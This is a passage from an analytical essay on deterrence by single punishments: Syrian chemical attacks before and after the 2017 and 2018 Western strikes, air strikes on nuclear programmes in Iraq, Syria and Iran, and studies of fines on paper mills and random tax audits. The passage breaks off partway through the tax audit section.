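American, British and French missiles hit government sites on 14 April. By then, the chemical attack had helped the government take a town it had besieged for years. Even a leader who expected the missiles might have thought the attack worthwhile. Brookings reasoned that Assad would not have ordered it unless he thought he could withstand another barrage.

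### What happened before and after

Schneider and Lütkefend, of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. They accepted 336 and rated each by the strength of its evidence. The lowest accepted rating required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources, and the highest required confirmation by a competent international body or three highly reliable independent sources.

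They attribute about 98% of the accepted attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. About 90% happened after August 2013. They report that 89% involved chlorine, which matches its share of the attacks where they could identify the agent. The agent in another 83 attacks is unknown.

The table counts the attacks on their list in the six months before and after each event.

| Event | All attacks, before | All attacks, after | Sarin, before | Sarin, after |
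|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament deal, 14 September 2013 | 34 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| American strike, 7 April 2017 | 45 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Three-country strike, 14 April 2018 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 17 attacks after the first strike include two on the day of the strike. Weak evidence doesn't explain the declines, because the totals still fall from 25 to 1, from 34 to 10, and from 12 to 0 without the attacks in the lowest accepted category of evidence.

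However, the result depends heavily on the choice of six months. There were 5 attacks in the first six months after the 2013 deal and 55 in the next six, most of them with chlorine. A count that stopped in March 2014 would have made the deal look like a success.

The 2017 strike may have prevented some attacks, but much of the decline in attacks had happened before the missiles were launched. Of the 45 attacks in the six months before the strike, 23 were in Aleppo province, where the government was fighting to recapture the city of Aleppo. That battle ended in December 2016, almost four months before the strike. Outside the province, attacks fell only from 22 to 16. Comparing three months on each side of the strike instead of six gives a fall from 15 to 11.

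The 2018 figures have a similar problem. Of the 24 attacks before the second strike, 21 were in Damascus or the surrounding province, mostly in Eastern Ghouta. Douma's surrender had removed the main target there six days before the strike.

Attacks had also been falling for years. The list has 88 in 2014, 98 in 2015, 55 in 2016, 36 in 2017 and 21 in 2018. Any fall after either strike therefore has to be compared with this existing decline. However, the 21 attacks in 2018 all came before the second strike, in little more than three months, and were a sharp increase on the months before.

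### Three verdicts on similar evidence

After the Douma attack but before the second strike, Brookings concluded that a single strike was clearly not enough to deter Assad. It relied on civilian casualty figures from the Violations Documentation Center, a monitoring group. Counting deaths gives a few large attacks most of the weight, so the Douma attack, similar in scale to the one on Khan Shaykhun a year earlier, determined Brookings's conclusion.

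De Bruijne and van der Meer (2018) were more positive in *Chemical weapons in Syria*, a policy brief for Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations. They thought military retaliation had temporarily stopped chemical attacks and diplomatic condemnation had not. Existing counts ranged from 34 incidents verified by a UN commission to 212 documented by the Syrian Archive, a group that checks videos of the war. De Bruijne and van der Meer matched incidents across several lists and, for 2017 and 2018, added reports from ACLED, a project that records political violence. ACLED had not checked these incidents against physical or digital evidence.

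They found seven drops in reported attacks. One came at the start of the war, and they thought another probably resulted from troop movements. Two followed OPCW announcements about the destruction of Syria's declared weapons. The other three followed Obama's threat and each of Trump's two strikes. After Khan Shaykhun, they found no reported attack for about two and a half months, until 22 June 2017. After Douma, they had found none by early July 2018, when they were writing. They noted that this correlation did not prove that the strikes had caused the lulls.

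Their lull of 2017 is much less clear on Schneider and Lütkefend's list, which has four attacks between 22 and 30 April. Three of these have the lowest accepted rating, so a stricter researcher might leave them out, but the fourth has stronger support. The list then has no attacks for 53 days, but a pause of that length was not unusual. There were also gaps of 63 days in early 2016 and 88 days in the autumn of 2017, neither of which followed a strike.

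The two sources also disagree about 2016. De Bruijne and van der Meer describe nearly eight months with only two attacks after the OPCW's announcement in January. Schneider and Lütkefend list 14 attacks by the end of July, although nine have the lowest accepted rating. Whether a lull appears can therefore depend on whether poorly documented attacks are counted. If the government paused because of OPCW announcements, as de Bruijne and van der Meer suggest, it sometimes did so without any new threat of force.

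Schneider and Lütkefend gave the strikes the most credit. They wrote in February 2019 that the United States and its allies had succeeded in "reestablishing deterrence" each time, because there had been no new sarin attacks since 2017 and no new chlorine attacks since 2018. They judged each strike by a different chemical. The 2017 strike counts as a success because sarin attacks stopped, even though the government carried out many more chlorine attacks in the following year. That strike fails the Brookings test, which is based on deaths from any chemical.

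GPPi's later project page, *The Scale and Logic of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria*, gave a more pessimistic assessment, that even after two rounds of strikes, other countries were still struggling to find ways to curb repeated attacks. By then, the Syrian government had apparently used chlorine again.

### Why did the attacks stop in 2018?

The lull after the Douma attack needs a better explanation than the 2017 lull does, because it lasted much longer. Before April 2018, the longest gap between attacks on Schneider and Lütkefend's list was 117 days, after the Ghouta attack. The next reported attack after Douma came more than 13 months later.

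A lack of places left to attack may explain the lull in chemical attacks in 2018, but it explains the later lull less well. Chemical attacks tended to rise during major battles, and by the summer of 2018 the government had retaken most rebel areas outside the north-west. But it attacked the north-west in 2019 and again in the winter of 2019–20, in the sort of campaign that had earlier brought waves of chlorine attacks.

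Assad's military success is not a sufficient explanation either. The government used chlorine when it was losing Idlib in 2015, but also when it was winning in Aleppo in 2016 and Eastern Ghouta in 2018. Victory might eventually have made chemical weapons unnecessary, as Knopf suggests, but a strong military position had not stopped the government from using them before.

Observers could also have missed attacks. De Bruijne and van der Meer thought this unlikely, because many attacks hit crowded towns and nearly every news outlet wanted such stories. They worried more about false accusations. Schneider and Lütkefend suspected that the true number of attacks was significantly higher than their count, particularly early in the war, when doctors had little training in recognising chemical injuries. By 2018, local groups were better at collecting evidence. Documentation was strongest in the remaining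 rebel areas in the north-west, because these groups could work fairly freely there and take samples across the Turkish border. Observers would probably have noticed a series of attacks on towns, but could more easily have missed small attacks on fighters in remote trenches.

The 2018 strike may also have worked better because it was larger. It probably did little to physically prevent chlorine attacks, since in 2019 Schneider and Lütkefend were still urging governments to target the transport helicopters that dropped most of the chlorine and the factories that made the bombs. Only 10 to 15 of the air force's 51 helicopters of this type were flying by July 2018, so destroying a few would have made such attacks harder. If the strike deterred Assad, it probably did so by changing what he expected from the next one.

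Finally, Trump and his allies had shown that they would punish chlorine attacks. Schneider and Lütkefend count 227 of these attacks between 2013 and the day of the Douma attack. The 2017 strike followed a sarin attack, so it gave Assad little reason to expect a strike over chlorine, and he kept using it. After Douma, the United States, Britain and France said publicly that they would respond immediately with military force to any chemical attack, including one with chlorine.

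This explanation fits the pattern of attacks best. Sarin attacks stopped after the strike over sarin, and chlorine attacks stopped for more than a year after the strike over chlorine. But Assad could reasonably have concluded from Douma that a small attack would still go unpunished, because the allies had not used force over the earlier chlorine attacks in Eastern Ghouta and did so only when dozens of civilians died on camera.

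The larger strike, the new willingness to punish chlorine attacks and the fall of Eastern Ghouta all came within about a week, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Kabana

*The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) reports that government forces fired chlorine-filled rockets on 19 May 2019 at rebels dug in on a remote front line near Kabana, a village in the north-west. Four months later, the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, confirmed that Syria had used chlorine, but no strike followed.

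If the government did use chlorine, the second strike did not end chemical attacks for good. The attack was also smaller and more remote than Douma, as the displacement view predicts. But one incident is weak evidence of a new strategy, especially when the main public confirmation came from a government hostile to Assad.

The American response is a useful test of the reputation models. The United States had promised an immediate response to any use of chlorine, publicly confirmed that Syria had used it, and then didn't use force. In the running example, the actor resumes violating the prohibition after a lapse like this. But in the spring of 2020, Schneider and Lütkefend still listed Kabana as the last reported attack, so one unpunished violation didn't lead to a new wave of attacks in the following year. Assad may have seen the lapse as an exception or had other reasons to hold back.

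Their updated total was 349 confirmed attacks out of 519 reports, 13 more than they had counted in 2019, so some of the counts in the table may be slightly low. There is less evidence for the years between 2020 and Assad's fall in December 2024, but Moran, Bowen and Knopf agree that he did not use chemical weapons as his government collapsed.

### What Syria had kept

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and counts of attacks don't measure possession. In July 2020, the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, to declare any chemical weapons it still had, and to explain the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021, the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges in the organisation,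 but Assad's government still didn't comply.

The inspectors learned much more after Assad fell, because the new government let them into places they could not enter before. In May 2026, OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that Syria had originally declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and that the inspectors now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. They had visited more than 20 of these. Of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved, and some of these concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

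That month, the inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared locations. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reported that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in Latamenah in 2017 and 25 rockets like those used in Ghouta in 2013. The mission also mentioned ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. At a UN Security Council meeting in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had long ago compromised itself, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

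Syria's new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, and it wants to regain the country's rights in the OPCW. But the OPCW independently reported the undeclared bombs and rockets, so the main finding doesn't depend on the government's word.

Some weapons may never be found. Army investigators were trying to find out what had happened to 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he didn't believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

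In August 2026, the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such effort since 2014. In early November, inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

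### End, lull and displacement in one case

The hidden weapons make deterrence a more likely reason than a lack of means for the end of sarin attacks after April 2017. Syria still had bombs of the type used in Latamenah, and Schneider and Lütkefend say the air force also dropped that type on Khan Shaykhun. Syria's new government says there were ingredients for sarin as well. However, nobody has shown that the old stock was ready to use, and a hidden reserve is worth keeping even if it takes weeks to prepare.

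The record of sarin use is therefore the best evidence in this case that one punishment can end a particular violation. But the United States had already threatened Syria in 2013 and struck again in 2018, so Assad was not responding to a single act. We can't tell from the record what he would have done without the second strike.

Chlorine attacks show how limited that success was. The most complete list of attacks shows a pause of at most a few weeks after the first strike. A year later, chlorine helped the government take Douma. The pause after the second strike was much longer, but it ended, at least briefly, with an attack at Kabana. If there were no more chlorine attacks after that, the government's victories on the ground contributed to a lasting end, and the second strike may have too.

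The strongest evidence is for displacement from sarin to chlorine, which began with the deal of 2013. Sarin attacks became rare for more than three years, while the government repeatedly dropped chlorine on towns. The chlorine attacks killed far fewer people than the Ghouta attack, which is a benefit, but they still helped to drive people from their homes and force towns to surrender. The government also secretly kept part of its chemical arsenal through both strikes and the OPCW's sanctions until it lost power.

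## Does destroying a weapons programme once end it?

If the strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 deterred Assad, they did so mainly by changing what he expected to happen if he used chemical weapons again. An attack on a nuclear reactor also takes away the means of breaking the prohibition.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, in which engineers have raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than 1% to about 90%. Producing either takes large plants and years of work, so an attack on the plants can delay a programme, though the length of the delay varies.

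**years to a weapon = work remaining ÷ work done per year**

Suppose a state has 10 units of work left to build a weapon and completes one a year. An attack that adds 10 units increases the time remaining from 10 years to 20. But if the state responds by tripling its effort, it finishes in less than 7 years, sooner than if nobody had attacked.

There are few cases to learn from. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) counts arguably three outside wider bombing campaigns. The targets were a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

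### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s attacked Osirak, a site near Baghdad where France had supplied two research reactors. In less than two minutes they destroyed the larger one, which had not yet started operating. Israel had tried to stop the reactor before. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores in April 1979 by setting off explosions at a French plant.

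The raid left Iraq with its scientists and the roughly 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had sent as fuel in 1980. Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and Jafar eventually ran a secret weapons programme. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him Iraq would need something to deter Israel.

Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures come from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability is disputed. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Some of the growth may also reflect a change of method, because Iraq now had to build enrichment plants itself instead of buying a reactor.

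Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visited the sites Iraq had declared. Jafar reportedly argued for staying: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Reiter adds that the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and to use walls that would blow away in an attack but leave the structure quick to repair.

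Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used newer Iraqi sources and went further than Reiter, concluding that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her as finding that Iraq's earlier nuclear work was drifting and had little consistent political support. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Hamza's memoir. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid helped turn a vague option into a determined effort, as well as driving a violation into hiding.

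The Duelfer Report, the CIA's final account of the search for Iraq's weapons after 2003, supports at least the claim that the Osirak raid pushed Iraq's programme into greater secrecy. It concludes that the raid and Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

### The case that the raid bought time

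Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, made the more modest claim that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to stop it for good.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett held that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which raised supply, scientific and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame. Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this, agreeing that the attack pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

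How much time Iraq lost depends on how quickly the reactor could have produced plutonium, and estimates of that rate differ widely. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and even that assumes a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Whose estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
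| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, which Reiter thinks is far too high. Reiter also argues that Iraq couldn't have made the plutonium unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France could have responded by cutting off the supply.

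Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, thought Iraq could have evaded them. Iraq had blocked inspectors for a few months in 1980, on the pretext that an Iranian air raid had made the plant unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during those months and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. He also expects that cameras would have watched the reactor pool, but this argument is weaker because Iraq and the IAEA had not yet settled the detailed inspection arrangements when Israel attacked.

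By August 1990, Iraq's secret programme had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected it to produce enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. After invading Kuwait that month, Iraq also started a crash programme to build a bomb with the French fuel that had survived the raid. The size of the programme surprised UN inspectors when they arrived in 1991, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

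The lack of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid worked, because Iraq also hadn't solved the problems of designing a weapon, most of which it would have faced with plutonium too. Pollack is right that a short delay can be enough if something else ends the programme in the meantime, but Israel could hardly have expected in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later.

### Iraq under inspection, 1991 to 2003

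The 1991 war effectively ended Iraq's nuclear programme, as Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*. The bombing alone could not have done so, because the attackers didn't know where most of the sites were. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the air campaign began. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty sites.

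As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear programme, and a UN special commission handled the rest. They could demand entry to sites Iraq had never declared, which the IAEA had not done in the 1980s. Fuhrmann credits inspections with helping to curtail Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme, which was separate from the centrifuges.

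Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. That September, Iraqi forces held a team for four days in a Baghdad car park because it had found documents about the weapons programme. Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it later couldn't prove they were gone. It disclosed much more in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

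The United States fired cruise missiles at a nuclear-related factory in Iraq in January 1993. In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over four nights in Operation Desert Fox. Fuhrmann identifies one of the targets as a plant relevant to nuclear work. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back until November 2002.

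After the invasion of 2003, American-led teams searched the country and questioned the scientists. The Duelfer Report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and given up its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. Saddam still hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once the sanctions ended. The main violation still under way was the much smaller one of building the Al Samoud 2, a missile that flew somewhat further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Inspectors were destroying these missiles when the war began.

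The later strikes probably did little to end the nuclear programme, which had stopped years before Desert Fox. If anything, Desert Fox left other governments worse informed, because they lost their inspectors for almost four years. But Iraq did not restart the programme in those years, so the inspectors can't have been the only restraint. Sanctions kept money and equipment scarce, though they also caused severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Since inspections, sanctions and the threat of force overlapped for most of the period, the outcome doesn't show how well any of them would have worked alone.

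Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even though it had little left to hide. According to the Duelfer Report, one reason was that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. He also feared that inspectors would pass information about his security to his enemies, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on him.

American and British officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons. If 90% of states with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors and only 10% of states without them would, obstruction should raise that estimate to 90%. But if 70% of states without weapons would also obstruct inspectors, because they have other reasons for secrecy, the estimate should rise only to 56%. Officials in 2002 had good reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had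 deceived inspectors before, but they gave too little weight to the other reasons Saddam might have had for obstructing inspections.

### Al-Kibar

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. In April 2008, American intelligence officials said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to producing plutonium. Syria denied this. It cleared away the ruins, put up another building there and let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

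Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. The civil war explains why it couldn't have done so later, especially after Islamic State seized the area in 2014. But Syria's government was secure for the three and a half years between the bombing and the start of the war in 2011, and as far as outsiders know, it didn't try to rebuild then either.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief offers a likely reason. She suggests that states at an early stage may find the cost of starting over unacceptable and have trouble finding another supplier. Syria had relied on North Korea for the reactor, and the attack exposed that relationship. A new reactor would also have been much harder to hide than the chemical munitions that Syria secretly kept for years. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, which may have made it easier for Assad to accept the loss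 without retaliating. Fear of another attack probably mattered too, but we would expect the same restraint from a government that had no way to replace its reactor.

Inspectors have since found signs that the work involved more than one building. In 2024, the IAEA took samples at three places it suspected of having links to al-Kibar. In September 2025, it reported finding a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of them. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Syria's new government, which had let inspectors return to that location in June 2025, said it had no information that could explain the particles. They could date from before the 2007 attack, so they don't show that anyone resumed the work afterwards. Still, it took the IAEA 17 years and Assad's growing weakness to get samples from these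 places, so any rebuilding could also have gone undetected.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme was much larger and older when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. The day before, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel bombed nuclear facilities and other targets until 24 June, and the United States struck the three most important nuclear sites, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, on 22 June. President Trump claimed that the US strikes had completely destroyed the programme, according to Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, assessed the damage as severe but said some sensitive capabilities might have survived.

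The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the attacks began. Nobody outside Iran has since been able to confirm where it is. By the agency's yardstick, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, or about 44 kilograms per bomb.

Little work remains to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%. Natural uranium containing one kilogram of uranium-235 weighs about 140 kilograms. Uranium containing the same amount weighs 1.7 kilograms at 60% enrichment and 1.1 kilograms at 90%. Ignoring losses, enrichment to 60% removes more than 99% of the material that must be removed to reach 90%. A small hidden plant could therefore do the rest, and a strike that wrecks the large plants but misses the enriched uranium leaves most of the earlier work intact.

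Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented their visit. Diplomats suspect that the facility is in tunnels that the attackers targeted, according to a November 2026 Reuters report relayed in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Its exact location and condition remain unknown.

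#### Inspectors lose access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, has published what it says is the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which describes what happened next. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones.

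A second war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended. Attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June, the IAEA reported that it couldn't say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

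For a while that month, inspectors seemed close to returning. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they would get into the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. The inspectors did not get in. In September, 23 of the board's 35 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any penalty, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. Fighting between Iran and the United States was flaring up again that week.

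On 18 November 2026, Grossi told reporters that the agency didn't know where the material was or what had happened to it, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The next day, the United States, France, Germany and Britain said the Bushehr power plant was the only site in Iran where inspectors had worked since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

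None of this proves that Iran has moved the uranium into a weapons programme, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. The IAEA has concluded only that it can't rule out diversion. Iraq's history is a reason to take the distinction between possible and proven diversion seriously. The cases differ in an important way, though, because outsiders in 2002 didn't know whether Iraq had banned weapons, whereas inspectors had measured Iran's uranium.

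The two sides disagree about who should act first. In their joint statement in November, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the real purpose of inspecting the bombed sites was probably to find out how well the American weapons had worked. The Western governments replied that no state can suspend its inspection duties on its own. Iran has an obvious interest in demanding guarantees, but a state that discloses the location of its surviving uranium does show its enemies where to strike. It would need an unusually credible assurance against attack before disclosing it.

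The United States has offered $20 million for information about the programme. Grossi declined to comment on the reward but said inspectors provide the best and most credible information.

#### Signs of rebuilding

Satellite images show construction at several places but rarely reveal its purpose. The clearest case of rebuilding is Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex near Tehran that Israel has attacked at least twice since 2024. Analysts think Iran carried out nuclear weapons experiments there about twenty years ago. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, reported extensive repairs and stronger defences in July, even though Iran had promised to freeze its nuclear programme during talks with Washington. By mid-September the work was advancing rapidly, with more blast protection, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite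 images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*.

Bermudez (2026) found in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* that there was more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear facility, in 2026 than at any earlier time. Another large underground complex is under construction at Behjatabad, between Natanz and Isfahan, where work began in December 2025, about six months after the first strikes. Israel National News' *Satellite images reveal mysterious facility in Iran* reported in late November 2026 that one analyst thinks the complex resembles a missile base. The Washington institute can't rule out a nuclear purpose but has found no direct evidence of one, and Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* notes that nothing links the site to the missing uranium.

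Supporters of the strikes can point to CNN's 2026 review of satellite images, which found no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. If Iran isn't enriching uranium elsewhere, the attacks have stopped its stock from growing for well over a year, a substantial delay to a programme that was still producing uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025.

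The attacks also made the delay hard to measure. Before them, the IAEA could state Iran's uranium stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The attacks ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium, though Iran had already been withholding answers about its past work.

In her 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer expected attacks to be least effective against states like Iran, which could already produce material for a bomb but whose leaders didn't seem to agree on building one. An attack might lead them to agree to build it. There is no public evidence that Iran's leaders have decided to do so, but outsiders would now find it much harder to tell if they had.

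### When one strike lasted

Of these attacks, only the one on al-Kibar appears to have ended a programme by itself. The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered.

| | Iraq after 1981 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Syria after 2007 | Iran since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the programme depend on one vulnerable site? | Yes, for plutonium | No | Largely | No |
| Did it need a foreign supplier? | Yes for the reactor, less for enrichment | Partly | Yes | Mostly not |
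| How much did its own scientists know? | Enough to try another route | A great deal | Apparently little | A great deal |
| Could inspectors look for hidden work afterwards? | No, declared sites only | Yes, except 1998–2002 | Barely | No |
| Nuclear outcome | Larger secret programme | Ended | No known rebuilding | Unsettled |

These conditions can partly substitute for each other. Syria kept inspectors away but apparently couldn't replace its reactor without foreign help. Iraq in the 1990s had thousands of people who knew how to restart its programme, but inspections and sanctions made that difficult. After losing a reactor in 1981, Iraq had the knowledge and faced almost no outside scrutiny, so Saddam could respond with a bigger effort elsewhere.

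An attacker may also use up its best opportunity with its first strike. A discussion of Osirak on History News Network calls the raid a one-time benefit for Israel, because later targets were dispersed and hardened and intelligence about them was poor. Reiter makes the same point about Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which all learned from the raid. A strike on one vulnerable site gives every government that sees it a reason to build its own programme differently.

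Inspection is therefore the main way to make a strike's effects last against a state that can rebuild by itself, but it is also the condition that a strike is most likely to destroy. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections in 1991 only after losing a war, while under sanctions that it badly wanted to end. Iran has so far refused to accept them without guarantees against another attack, which Israel seems unwilling to give. In late November 2026, Israel's military spokesman said the country was prepared to strike Iran again, without American participation if necessary.

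## How long does one fine, audit or crackdown work?

Air strikes have hit only a few nuclear programmes, and in most of those cases wars or sanctions make the strikes' effect hard to isolate. Studies of tax and environmental penalties give a much better idea of how long one punishment works, because researchers can compare the thousands of people and companies punished with similar ones that were not.

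### One fine, many paper mills

Large American pulp and paper mills must report the pollution levels in the waste water they release into rivers every month, so regulators can see violations without sending an inspector. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines records from 217 of these mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills violated their limits 423 times, but regulators issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

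After regulators fined one mill, violations across the state were about 64% less likely over the next year. In the second year they were about 27% less likely, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. When Shimshack and Ward added the fined mill's own extra response, the estimated reduction rose only slightly, to 67%. This is close to what the chain-store models predict. But the effect shrank by more than half within two years, as it would if beliefs about the regulator faded.

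Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect on violations. An extra inspection reduced violations for about a year, but by much less than a fine did.

Because there were only 24 fines, a few unusual ones could have influenced the result. A fine also tends to follow a bad period, which might have ended without it. This probably explains little of the result, because unusually bad months at a mill had almost no relation to its record four months later, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A bigger worry is that a regulator that starts issuing fines may also be getting stricter in other ways.

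The mills could also have responded to a fine by falsifying their reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine, and found no sign that they did. Employees also risk prison for false reports, while the company pays the fine for pollution.

In a follow-up study, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that many mills already within their limits reduced their discharges further when regulators fined someone else. They may have wanted a wider margin of safety. A count of violations misses these reductions, so it can understate what a fine achieves.

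### What a tax office learns from an audit

Many people report more income after a tax audit. In the simplest economic model of tax evasion, an audit has no effect on later behaviour, because taxpayers already know how likely an audit is and what the penalties are.

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain, where the tax office picks some people for audit at random. It selected more than 53,000 tax returns between 1998/99 and 2008/09 and carried out about two-thirds of the audits. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) compared the people it selected with similar taxpayers it could have selected but didn't. Because the choice was random, any later difference between the two groups should be due to the audits.

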